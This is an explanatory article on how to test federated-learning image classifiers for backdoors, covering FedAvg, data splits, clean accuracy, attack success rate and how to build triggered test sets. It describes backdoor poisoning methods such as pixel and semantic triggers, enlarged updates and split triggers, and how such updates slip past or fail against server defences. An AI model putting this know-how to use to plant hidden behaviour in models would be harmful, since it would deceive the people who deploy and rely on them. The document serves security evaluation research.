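# Testing a poisoned federated model on clean images and on images that carry the trigger

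## Federated learning, backdoors and the two questions a test must answer

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but private.

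The server never sees the data, so it cannot directly check how a participant trained. A hostile participant can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input. Researchers therefore test such a model twice, once on ordinary images and once on images that carry the pattern.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and the usual word for a participant is a client. A round goes like this:

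1. The server picks some of the clients at random.
2. It sends each of them the current global model.
3. Each selected client trains the model on its own data, typically by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in many small steps that reduce its errors.
4. Each client sends the server an update, meaning the difference between the parameters after its training and before.
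5. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model.

The last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In the form that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give it, the formula is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,(w_k - G_t), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

where

- $G_t$ is the list of the global model's parameters at the start of round $t$,
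- $S_t$ is the set of clients that the server selected for that round,
- $w_k$ is the list of parameters that client $k$ has after its own training, so that $w_k - G_t$ is its update,
- $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and
- $p_k$ is the weight of client $k$ in the average.

Suppose a round has three clients with 600, 300 and 100 images, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training changes a parameter by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4 on these clients, the server changes it by 0.12 − 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.13.

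Published versions of the algorithm differ in how much influence they give one client. The version that McMahan and colleagues printed sums over all clients, although only the selected ones have trained in that round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives every selected client the same weight and multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the experimenter sets. In its image experiments $n$ was 100, $\eta$ was 1 and ten clients trained per round, so each round moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of those clients' models. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, also uses equal weights, because a hostile client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

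Some more elaborate rules try to discard suspicious updates, but plain averaging is also used in practice. Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators from industry and academia, and list no security guarantee of this kind for 11 of them.

Random selection limits how often an attacker can take part. If ten of 100 clients are selected each round, a single hostile client takes part in one round in ten on average, and its chance of being selected in five given consecutive rounds is one in 100,000. Even with ten hostile clients, about a third of the rounds include none of them. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs to control around 70 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten places in a round. In many experiments, every round instead includes a fixed number of attackers, which makes an attack look stronger than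 it would be in practice.

### CIFAR-10 and clients with unlike data

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The photographs fall into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, exactly 1,000 from each class. Bagdasaryan et al. and Dao et al. each simulate 100 clients on CIFAR-10, select ten per round and train a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network.

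No real clients own these photographs, so an experimenter has to divide them among simulated clients. Assigning them at random gives every client roughly the same mix of classes, which makes the data IID (independent and identically distributed). Among real users, one person may photograph dogs and another ships, and neither collection represents the whole population. Data whose distribution differs from client to client are non-IID. To simulate an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by digit, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had examples of only two digits.

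The common method now is a Dirichlet split, which lets the experimenter set the amount of skew with one number. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw such a list for each client:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

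The vector $q$ holds the client's share of each class, $p$ is the overall class mix (one tenth per class for CIFAR-10) and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. Each of 100 clients then received 500 images in the proportions $q$. Every client gets the overall mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and images of a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

Skewed data can lower a federated model's accuracy even without an attacker. In the most skewed settings that Hsu and colleagues tried, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place. A poor score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

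Values of $\alpha$ from different papers do not always mean the same thing. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones instead of a list of shares. With ten classes, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 in that convention equals an $\alpha$ of 5 in the convention of Hsu and colleagues, which gives a much milder skew than 0.5 would in theirs. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead divides each class among the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data. Dao and colleagues found backdoor papers using 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. They use 0.5 themselves, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9.

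### Backdoor, trigger and target label

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present. The trigger is the pattern, object or image feature that sets off the rule. The target label is the class that the attacker wants triggered images to receive. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an ordinary image whose true class is $y$, and $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added. If the backdoor works as its author intends, then for nearly all images

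$$f(x) = y \quad \text{but} \quad f(T(x)) = y^{*}$$

where $y^{*}$ is the target label.

The simplest triggers are patterns of pixels. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit, and in one variant a single pixel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on what they call semantic backdoors, where the trigger is part of the scene itself. Their target label was "bird", and their triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. There may be no $T$ that can add such a trigger, so someone has to find photographs that already have the feature, and CIFAR-10 contains only 30 suitable green cars. The trigger in *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) falls between these two types. The paper used an image-editing model to add realistic sunglasses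 to portraits to mislead a hair-colour classifier.

Somebody has to put a pixel pattern into the image, but a green car can drive past the camera without the attacker's help. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoors require control of both the training data and the test inputs, which is true of the pixel pattern but not of the green car.

A backdoor can have more than one target label. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to classify each triggered digit as the next digit up, but most federated experiments use a single target label for all triggered images.

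### Untargeted poisoning and adversarial examples

Poisoning is any attack on a model during its training, and a backdoor is one kind. Another kind, untargeted poisoning, aims to make the model worse at everything. NIST classes it as an attack on availability, because a model that is always wrong is useless, and notes that ordinary performance measures such as accuracy usually reveal it. *CARVY-FL* (2026) reports that in federated learning an untargeted attack lowers accuracy on clean data, which gives the operator a chance to respond or retrain, whereas a backdoor leaves that accuracy roughly unchanged. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction but studies untargeted attacks.

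Gu and colleagues call a backdoor "untargeted" if the trigger causes any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Such a backdoor still doesn't affect how the model classifies ordinary images, so it is not untargeted poisoning in the sense above. An attack can also target one class and still be easy to detect. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on collaborative learning in which an attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and got a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time. That attack used no trigger and made the model misclassify ordinary images of the class, so a normal validation set would have shown the damage.

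An adversarial example, unlike a backdoor, does not require tampering with the model. It is an input with a small, calculated change that makes the model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model that has not been tampered with. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that an adversarial example exploits the model's existing boundaries between classes, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries during training. This suggests that testing the same altered image on a model trained without the attack can help tell the two apart. If that model also misclassifies the image, the backdoor did not cause the error.

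In practice the two can overlap. Some recent attacks compute the trigger to suit the model, much as one would compute an adversarial example. Dao and colleagues tested one of these, IBA, and found success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had poisoned its updates.

### From BadNets to federated learning

Gu and colleagues studied backdoors outside federated learning. In their setting, the victim is a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. The customer keeps back some labelled images, tests the network on them and accepts it if its accuracy meets a target. An attacker in the trainer's position therefore wants the network both to pass this check and to misbehave on inputs that carry the trigger.

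Gu and colleagues found it easy to make a network that stays accurate on clean images and gives the attacker's chosen answer on triggered ones. On handwritten digits, they tried all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images. They also built a traffic-sign detector that read more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs.

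In federated learning, a hostile client controls everything about its own training, including the update it sends, but the server averages that update with those of honest clients, which dilutes the backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave an attacker a single client in a single round, poisoning the training data alone failed to introduce the backdoor. When the attacker also manipulated the update, the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose almost at once to nearly 100% and then declined gradually over later rounds, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer.

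Their paper also says that the attacker wants a global model with high accuracy on both its main task and the backdoor task, a definition that later work has mostly kept. They add that the high backdoor accuracy should last for several rounds after the attack, but they count even one round as success, because a security hole is dangerous even if someone patches it later.

### Stealth and effectiveness

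Because the attacker has two aims, a tester must check both whether the model looks normal on ordinary images (stealth) and whether the trigger works (effectiveness). Herath and colleagues, like most of the field, measure stealth by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and effectiveness by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label. Chen and colleagues also use "stealthiness" for an update's ability to get past the server's inspection, which testers cannot measure with either set of images.

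A single number cannot answer both questions. If the attacker's target label is "bird", a model that labels every image "bird" has an attack success rate of 100%. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, because 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are birds. Nobody would deploy this model, so it is useless as a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report a similar problem with their pixel-pattern attack, which needed 20,000 ordinary training images because otherwise the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. For this reason, Chen and colleagues object to papers that report attack success but not how much the attack reduced clean accuracy.

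Accuracy on clean images is not enough on its own either. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify each digit carrying the trigger as the next digit up. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor, so a customer choosing between them on that figure would have picked the backdoored one.

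## The clean test set and what accuracy on it shows

The clean test set is a collection of labelled images that do not carry the trigger and that no client trained on. In CIFAR-10 experiments it is normally the standard test set of 10,000 photographs. As a formula, clean accuracy is

$$\mathrm{CA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its true class, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 images, each image counts for 0.01 percentage points, so a model that gets 7,850 right has a clean accuracy of 78.5%. Clean accuracy is also called main-task accuracy or simply accuracy, and is abbreviated as MA, ACC, CACC or CDA.

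Skewed client data can lower accuracy even without an attacker, so a tester can't judge an attack's effect from an accuracy of 78.5% alone. The tester also needs to know what the model would have scored without the attack.

### Comparing the model with its unpoisoned twin

The unpoisoned twin is a second model that the experimenter trains in the same way but without the attack. The useful figure is the difference between the two:

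$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{CA}(G^{\text{twin}}_t) - \mathrm{CA}(G_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the attacked global model at round $t$ and $G^{\text{twin}}_t$ is the twin at the same round. Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022), in *Sniper Backdoor*, call this drop "clean accuracy degradation".

The rounds have to match because a federated model usually keeps improving. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared accuracy before and after a long attack. Accuracy rose on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and they suggest that the models could benefit from continued training despite the attack. That may be true, but the rise does not show that the attack was harmless. If accuracy climbs from 86% to 87% under attack but would have reached 89% without it, the attack has lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

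The attacked model and its twin also need the same training settings. Dao and colleagues found that backdoor papers differ in how they split the data, in the server's and clients' learning rates, in how long each client trains, and in whether the server weights clients by dataset size. Any of these can affect accuracy. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained models on Fashion-MNIST with no attacker and changed only the skew of the data. Accuracy fell from 88% to 86% with one way of splitting the data and from 89% to 84% with another. A tester who compared an attacked model with a twin trained on less skewed data could easily blame the attacker for losses of this size.

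The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines the model's initial parameters, the order in which each client trains on its images, and which clients the server selects in each round. Two runs with different seeds may have quite different clients in their last few rounds, which matters when one client's images are mostly of dogs and another's are mostly of ships.

It is best to keep the hostile clients in the twin and have them train honestly on their own data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues split the data so that only the attacker had training images with the trigger feature, such as green cars. Deleting that client from the twin would remove all the green cars from its training data, and the comparison would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the missing images.

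Many experiments also include a defence, which can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced averaging with a median-based rule in a word-prediction task, accuracy without an attack fell from 19.3% to 16.2%. Comparing the attacked model with an unattacked one that has the same defence isolates the accuracy lost to the attack, while comparing it with a model that has neither attack nor defence gives the combined loss from both. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), which proposes a defence, uses a model with neither as its benchmark and reports that rival defences lost accuracy when they stopped the backdoor. Dao and colleagues measure each defended model's accuracy in runs without an attack, which is a good way to find the loss from the defence but does not measure the loss from the attack.

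### Why a rare group barely moves the average

Suppose a backdoor changes how the model classifies one group of images and nothing else. If the group makes up a share $s$ of the test set, and accuracy on it falls from $a$ to $b$, then overall accuracy falls by

$$\Delta = s\,(a - b)$$

The 30 images of green cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 make up 0.06% of its 50,000 training images. A test set of 10,000 images with the same share would contain six. If the twin classifies all six correctly and the backdoored model classifies them all as birds, clean accuracy falls by 0.06 points, for example from 78.50% to 78.44%. Even if the attacker used all three of the paper's triggers (63 images in total), clean accuracy would fall by only about 0.13 points.

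Clean accuracy ordinarily varies by much more than the effect of the green cars. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with eight triggers, each a different arrangement of 24 pixels, and the final clean accuracies ranged from 75.97% to 77.86%. That spread is about thirty times the effect of the green cars, though the shape of the trigger may account for some of it.

In their word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors at once, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. They call this drop negligible because the accuracy curve was already volatile. This is reasonable, though "negligible" here means too small to distinguish from noise rather than zero.

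Green cars carry the trigger, so strictly speaking they do not belong in the clean test set. If the tester removes them, the 0.06 points disappear. The next section describes the separate images used to test green cars. With a pixel-pattern trigger, $s$ is already zero because practically no ordinary photograph contains the pattern.

A measurable drop in clean accuracy is a side effect of the attack, which has made the model misclassify images the attacker was not targeting. A careful attacker can avoid most of the drop. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the large capacity of modern networks, which can learn a backdoor as well as the main task. They write that conventional metrics measure how well a model has learned the main task "but not what *else* it has learned".

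### Accuracy by class and by client

A tester can look for smaller effects by splitting up the average. The accuracy for one class $c$ is

$$A_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = c]$$

where $n_c$ is the number of test images whose true class is $c$. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the six green cars are worth 0.6 points of automobile accuracy, ten times their weight in the overall figure. That is still not much.

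Per-class accuracy is more useful than overall accuracy for detecting careless attacks. Some backdoors are meant to work only on images of one class, called the source class, and Abad and colleagues separately measure accuracy on clean images of that class. In the green-car attack, the source class is "automobile". If the model also misclassified one in five ordinary cars as birds, source-class accuracy would fall by about 20 points and overall accuracy by only two.

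Accuracy on the target class is not enough to check that class, because a model that labels images "bird" too often will probably classify more real birds correctly. The tester should also count the clean images of other classes that the model labels "bird" and compare that count with the twin's.

Averages become more misleading when some classes are much larger than others. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one, leaving 5,000 images in the large class and 500 in each of the others. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 70.8% they got with balanced data. But the mean of the ten per-class accuracies was only 52%. The large class had improved from 75.8% to 86.2% and was propping up the overall figure. (With a balanced test set, overall accuracy and mean per-class accuracy are the same number.)

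After an attack on both models, overall accuracy fell to 42.7% with balanced data and to 48% with unbalanced data. The unbalanced model's mean per-class accuracy was only 27%, so its higher overall accuracy does not show that it withstood the attack better. The attack was untargeted, so we can learn little about backdoors from the size of the losses, but overall accuracy can mislead in the same way when a model has a backdoor.

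The same thing can happen with clients. Suppose 100 clients each have the same number of test images, and one of them is a taxi firm whose cars are green. If a backdoor reduces the model's accuracy on the firm's photographs from 90% to 20%, the average over all clients falls by 0.7 percentage points. The firm would notice at once, because photographs of green cars are ordinary for it.

Khan and colleagues examined how much clients differ using FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, with 300 of the writers as clients. Without an attack, the global model's accuracy was 82%, and individual clients' accuracies were scattered around that figure. An untargeted attack reduced global accuracy to 66%, which overstated the accuracy most clients got. Only 4% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed evaluated clients individually. They did not measure how unevenly a backdoor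 affects clients' clean accuracy.

Breaking accuracy down by client does not always reveal a backdoor. Abad and colleagues study a malicious server that sends a backdoored model to one chosen client and an ordinary model to everyone else. They report up to 99% accuracy on both clean and triggered images. A tester would have to examine the victim's copy, and even that copy might perform normally on clean images.

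### Three meanings of stealth

Researchers in this field use "stealth" in at least three senses, one of which is high clean accuracy. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not in the others.

The second meaning, which Chen and colleagues also use, concerns the update that the hostile client sends. This update can stand out among the honest ones even if the resulting global model has normal accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a single-round attack in which the attacker enlarges its update so that it survives averaging. They accept that such an update may look easy to filter out, and they develop another version of the attack designed to look ordinary to the server.

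Dao and colleagues tested a single-round attack with enlarged updates on CIFAR-10. When the server used plain averaging, 99.4% of triggered images received the target label. When the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, the figure was 0.8%. A test on clean images would not have predicted this difference, which Dao and colleagues attribute to enlarged updates being noticeably different from honest ones.

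The third meaning is that people do not notice the trigger. A white square in the corner of a photograph is easy to see, while the sunglasses that Herath and colleagues added to portraits look like part of the scene. Clean accuracy does not measure this, because the clean test set contains no triggered images. Testing whether people notice a trigger requires showing them images that carry it.

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), a paper on text classifiers outside federated learning, separates these ideas better than most. It describes clean accuracy as a measure of stealth "at the model level", and separately assesses whether the altered sentences read naturally and whether they look suspicious among ordinary training examples. Federated papers could make the same distinction and add the update as a third item.

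### Attacks that visibly reduce clean accuracy

Backdoors appear to leave clean accuracy unchanged partly because most researchers let the attacker start only after the global model has converged, meaning that further training changes it little. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) also tried an earlier start, but the model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then poor and grew slowly, so the paper's main experiments begin the attack at round 314. Nguyen and colleagues also begin after convergence, and warn that attacking from the first round can leave the model with low accuracy and make it hard to train.

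An enlarged update works best when the honest updates roughly cancel each other out, as they do near convergence. Early in training, the honest clients are all still learning the same basic things, so their updates are large and do not cancel. The server adds them to the attacker's enlarged update, which produces a model that neither the attacker nor the honest clients were aiming for.

Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, measured clean accuracy on MNIST. They planted backdoors around rounds 10, 15 and 20 of a model that began to converge at about round 20. Clean accuracy usually dropped suddenly and then recovered over the following rounds. The drop was worse when the clients' data were more skewed. It was worst when several clients planted parts of the trigger one after another, and in the most difficult setting this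 attack may have stopped the model from converging.

The loss is often temporary, so a tester who looks only at the final model may miss it. It might also be larger on harder images. Accuracy on MNIST is unusually hard to damage. In one of the untargeted attacks that Khan and colleagues ran, with 20% of clients hostile, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10.

Late attacks can also do damage. Nguyen and colleagues had one attacker send a single enlarged update to a converged model and then let honest training continue for 100 rounds. Clean accuracy fell substantially in the attack round on all four datasets. The table compares accuracy 100 rounds after the attack with accuracy in a second experiment, in which the attacker took part in every round but did not enlarge its updates. Each figure is an average over eight triggers.

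| Dataset | One enlarged update, 100 rounds later | Attacker in every round, updates not enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.3% | 87.5% |
| MNIST | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 77.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27.5% | 52.9% |

Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, had clearly not recovered. The paper reports that accuracy in the second experiment ended slightly below its starting level, so the single enlarged update seems to have lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. The paper describes the other three datasets as largely recovered. This is debatable for Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was still five points below that in the second experiment. But that experiment ran for 200 rounds, so the gap may just reflect the extra training. A comparison at the same round with a matching model that never received the enlarged update would have settled this.

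These results are much worse than those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who saw no effect on main-task accuracy from a single-round attack on CIFAR-10, and the reason is unclear. The later paper used pixel patterns as triggers, while the earlier one mostly used features of the scene. The server's learning rate, which affects how far an enlarged update moves the global model, may also have played a part, but Nguyen and colleagues give it as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

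Experiments with several independent attackers show that a fall in clean accuracy doesn't imply a working backdoor. As the number of attackers on Tiny-ImageNet rose from one to eight, each with its own trigger and target label, clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 38.3%. With eight attackers, the triggers worked on an average of only 0.02% of images.

In another run, eight attackers each sent one enlarged update, ten rounds apart. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet ended at 0.5%, while the last attacker's trigger worked 99.3% of the time. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 equally common classes, so a model that gives every image the same answer also scores 0.5%. The attacks therefore probably broke the model rather than successfully backdooring it.

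More recent work suggests that an attack can avoid losses on this scale. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, assume a single hostile client that the server selects about five times in 50 rounds. They tested their attack against 12 defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with two kinds of network, and reported minimal loss of accuracy and success rates of 70–100% in most scenarios. The 2024 collapse on Tiny-ImageNet therefore seems more likely to have been caused by a crude attack than by the dataset, and it is a poor guide to how visible a current attack would be.

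## The triggered test set and how attack success is counted

The triggered test set consists of images that carry the trigger, that no client trained on, and whose true class is not the target label. For a pixel-pattern trigger, the tester can make it from the clean test set. If the dataset is CIFAR-10 and the target label is "bird", the steps are:

1. Take the 10,000 test images.
2. Remove the 1,000 images of birds.
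3. Add the trigger to the raw pixels of the other 9,000 images.
4. Apply the same preprocessing that the model's ordinary inputs go through.
5. Run the model on every image.
6. Count the images that the model labels "bird".

The attack success rate (ASR) is this count divided by 9,000. If the model labels 7,200 of the images "bird", the ASR is 80%. As a formula,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq y^{*}} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i)) = y^{*}]$$

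where

- $y^{*}$ is the target label,
- $m$ is the number of test images whose true class $y_i$ is not the target label,
- $T(x_i)$ is the $i$-th image with the trigger added, and
- $f$ is the model together with its preprocessing.

Some papers call the same quantity backdoor accuracy, so a high "accuracy" of this kind is bad news for everyone but the attacker.

### The true label and other errors

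The ASR does not show what the model does with the triggered images that it doesn't assign to the target label. It may classify them correctly, or it may make some other mistake. The share that it still classifies correctly is the robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq y^{*}} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i)) = y_i]$$

(Elsewhere in machine learning, "robust accuracy" usually means accuracy on adversarial examples.) If OE is the share of triggered images that receive any other wrong label, then

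$$\mathrm{ASR} + \mathrm{RA} + \mathrm{OE} = 1$$

Suppose two models both have a clean accuracy of 78.5%, and a tester gets these results on triggered images:

| Model's answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Target label (ASR) | 5% | 5% |
| True label (robust accuracy) | 75% | 30% |
| Any other label | 20% | 65% |

The trigger barely affects model A, whose robust accuracy is close to its clean accuracy. It makes model B misclassify most of the images, but rarely as the attacker's target class. If the tester reported only the ASR, a defence that turned a backdoored model into model B would look as good as one that turned it into model A. The difference matters for a traffic-sign detector because mistaking a stop sign for any other sign is dangerous.

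Robust accuracy needs to be compared with clean accuracy because the model would have misclassified some triggered images even without the trigger. A model that misclassifies 21.5% of clean images will probably misclassify about the same share of triggered ones, even if the trigger has no effect.

### Why the tester removes the target class

If the model labels a triggered photograph of a bird "bird", the label is correct, so it is not evidence of a backdoor. If the tester left such photographs in the test set, they would count towards both the ASR and the robust accuracy, and the three shares above would add up to more than one.

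Including images of the target class in the triggered test set can greatly inflate the ASR. Suppose the target class is "bird", and a model without a backdoor classifies 95% of birds correctly and mistakes 0.5% of other images for birds, with or without the trigger. On a test set of 1,000 birds and 9,000 other images, it answers "bird" for 950 of the birds and 45 of the others. The apparent ASR is 9.95%, compared with 0.5% when the birds are excluded, so the model appears to have a backdoor that works about one time in ten.

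In general, let $q$ be the target class's share of the test set, and $h$ the share of triggered target-class images that the model labels correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}} = (1-q)\,\mathrm{ASR} + q\,h$$

The reported figure is too high by $q(h - \mathrm{ASR})$. With the same $q$ of 0.1 and $h$ of 0.95, a true ASR of 20% would be reported as 27.5%, while a true ASR of 95% would be reported correctly. The error is therefore largest when the ASR is low, which is usually when somebody is testing a defence. A defence that reduced the ASR from 95% to 1% would appear to have reduced it only to 10.4%.

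The apparent ASR of the harmless model above also depends on the number of classes. It would be 24% in a balanced task with four classes and about 1% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, follow the rule and explain it: they count only test samples whose true label is not the target, so that images of the target class do not inflate the result. Their defence brings the ASR on CIFAR-10 down to an average of 1.51%. If they had left the target class in, the same models would have scored about 11%. As a rule of thumb, an ASR far below 10% on a balanced ten-class test set suggests that the tester removed the target class. (The exception is a model that can no longer recognise the target class.)

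Not everyone seems to follow the rule. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, trained face-recognition models on photographs of ten volunteers, with objects such as sunglasses as triggers. For comparison, they trained models without a backdoor, which had a clean accuracy of 99–100% but an average ASR of 10% with each of three network designs.

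The most likely explanation is that the test set included photographs of the target person. Wenger and colleagues averaged their results over all ten possible targets. The model gives each photograph exactly one of ten labels, so if the test set is the same for every target, the average must be 10%, whatever the model's accuracy. If they had removed the target person's photographs each time, a 10% average would mean that the models misidentified about 90% of the remaining photographs, which is implausible for such accurate models.

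If this is right, it makes little difference to their main results, since most of their success rates are above 90%. It matters more for their weakest trigger, a pair of earrings, which had an ASR of 58% with one of the networks. The corrected figure would be about 53%, assuming the model recognised the target person correctly.

### Backdoors with other target mappings

The procedure so far assumes an all-to-one backdoor, which sends every class to a single target label. Other backdoors need a different test set or a different definition of success. The table shows these differences for CIFAR-10.

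| Type of backdoor | Triggered test images | The attack succeeds if the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, e.g. dogs to "bird" | 1,000 images of dogs | "Bird" |
| All-to-one | 9,000 images of everything but birds | "Bird" |
| All-to-all, each class to the next | All 10,000 images | The class after the true one |
| One trigger for each target label | Ten sets of 9,000, one per trigger | That trigger's target label |

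Dao and colleagues point out that Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last longer, was evaluated one-to-one, with class 5 as the source and class 2 as the target. These are dogs and birds in CIFAR-10, which numbers its classes from zero. One-to-one and all-to-one success rates are not directly comparable, because dogs may be easier or harder to turn into birds than ships are. A one-to-one test also does not show whether the backdoor is specific to dogs, since a model that labels every triggered image "bird" scores 100%. To check this, the tester also needs triggered images of the other classes.

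For an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, write the usual mapping as

$$G(y) = (y + 1) \bmod K$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and "mod" means that the last class goes back to the first. In CIFAR-10, a triggered cat should be labelled "deer", and a triggered truck should be labelled "airplane". No class is its own target, so the tester does not have to remove any images. The more general formula for the ASR is

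$$\mathrm{ASR}_G(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,G(y_i) \neq y_i} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i)) = G(y_i)]$$

where $m$ is now the number of images that the mapping sends to a class other than their own. It is important to compare each answer with the target for that particular image. All ten classes are targets of some kind here, so a tester who accepted any target label would find that every answer was a success.

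An all-to-all backdoor is harder for a model to learn because the model has to recognise both the trigger and the original class. Suppose the attack maps cats to "deer" and dogs to "frog". If the model detects the trigger on a cat but misclassifies the cat as a dog, it outputs "frog" and the attack fails. Clean accuracy should therefore be a rough upper limit on the ASR.

The experiments in the 2026 paper, which did not involve federated learning, are consistent with this. With a small white square on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the average ASR over five runs was 97.4% for one target label, 89.2% for two and 86.7% for ten. When only 0.2% of the training images carried the trigger, the ASR fell from 87.8% with one target to 43.8% with ten. With the number of targets unchanged, a more careful assignment of classes to targets raised the ASR by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4%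 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An ASR for a backdoor with several targets is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports which target each class was assigned to.

Other attacks use a different trigger for each target label. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) produce a trigger for every class at once, each a faint pattern covering the whole image. The tester then needs a separate test set for each trigger, excluding images of that trigger's target class. The results are also worth reporting separately, because an average ASR of 80% over ten triggers could mean that they all work fairly well, or that eight always work and two never do.

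### Triggers split among clients

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), the attacker splits the trigger into pieces, and each hostile client trains with only one of them. Hao and colleagues describe the attacker reassembling the pieces when using the finished model. The test should therefore use the assembled trigger, as Subramanian and colleagues do when they measure the ASR of DBA. No client trained on an image with the whole trigger, so this also tests whether the global model has combined what it learned from different clients.

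A tester can also add one piece of the trigger at a time to find out whether each piece works on its own. The result is not the ASR of the attack, and someone who tested only a single piece could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

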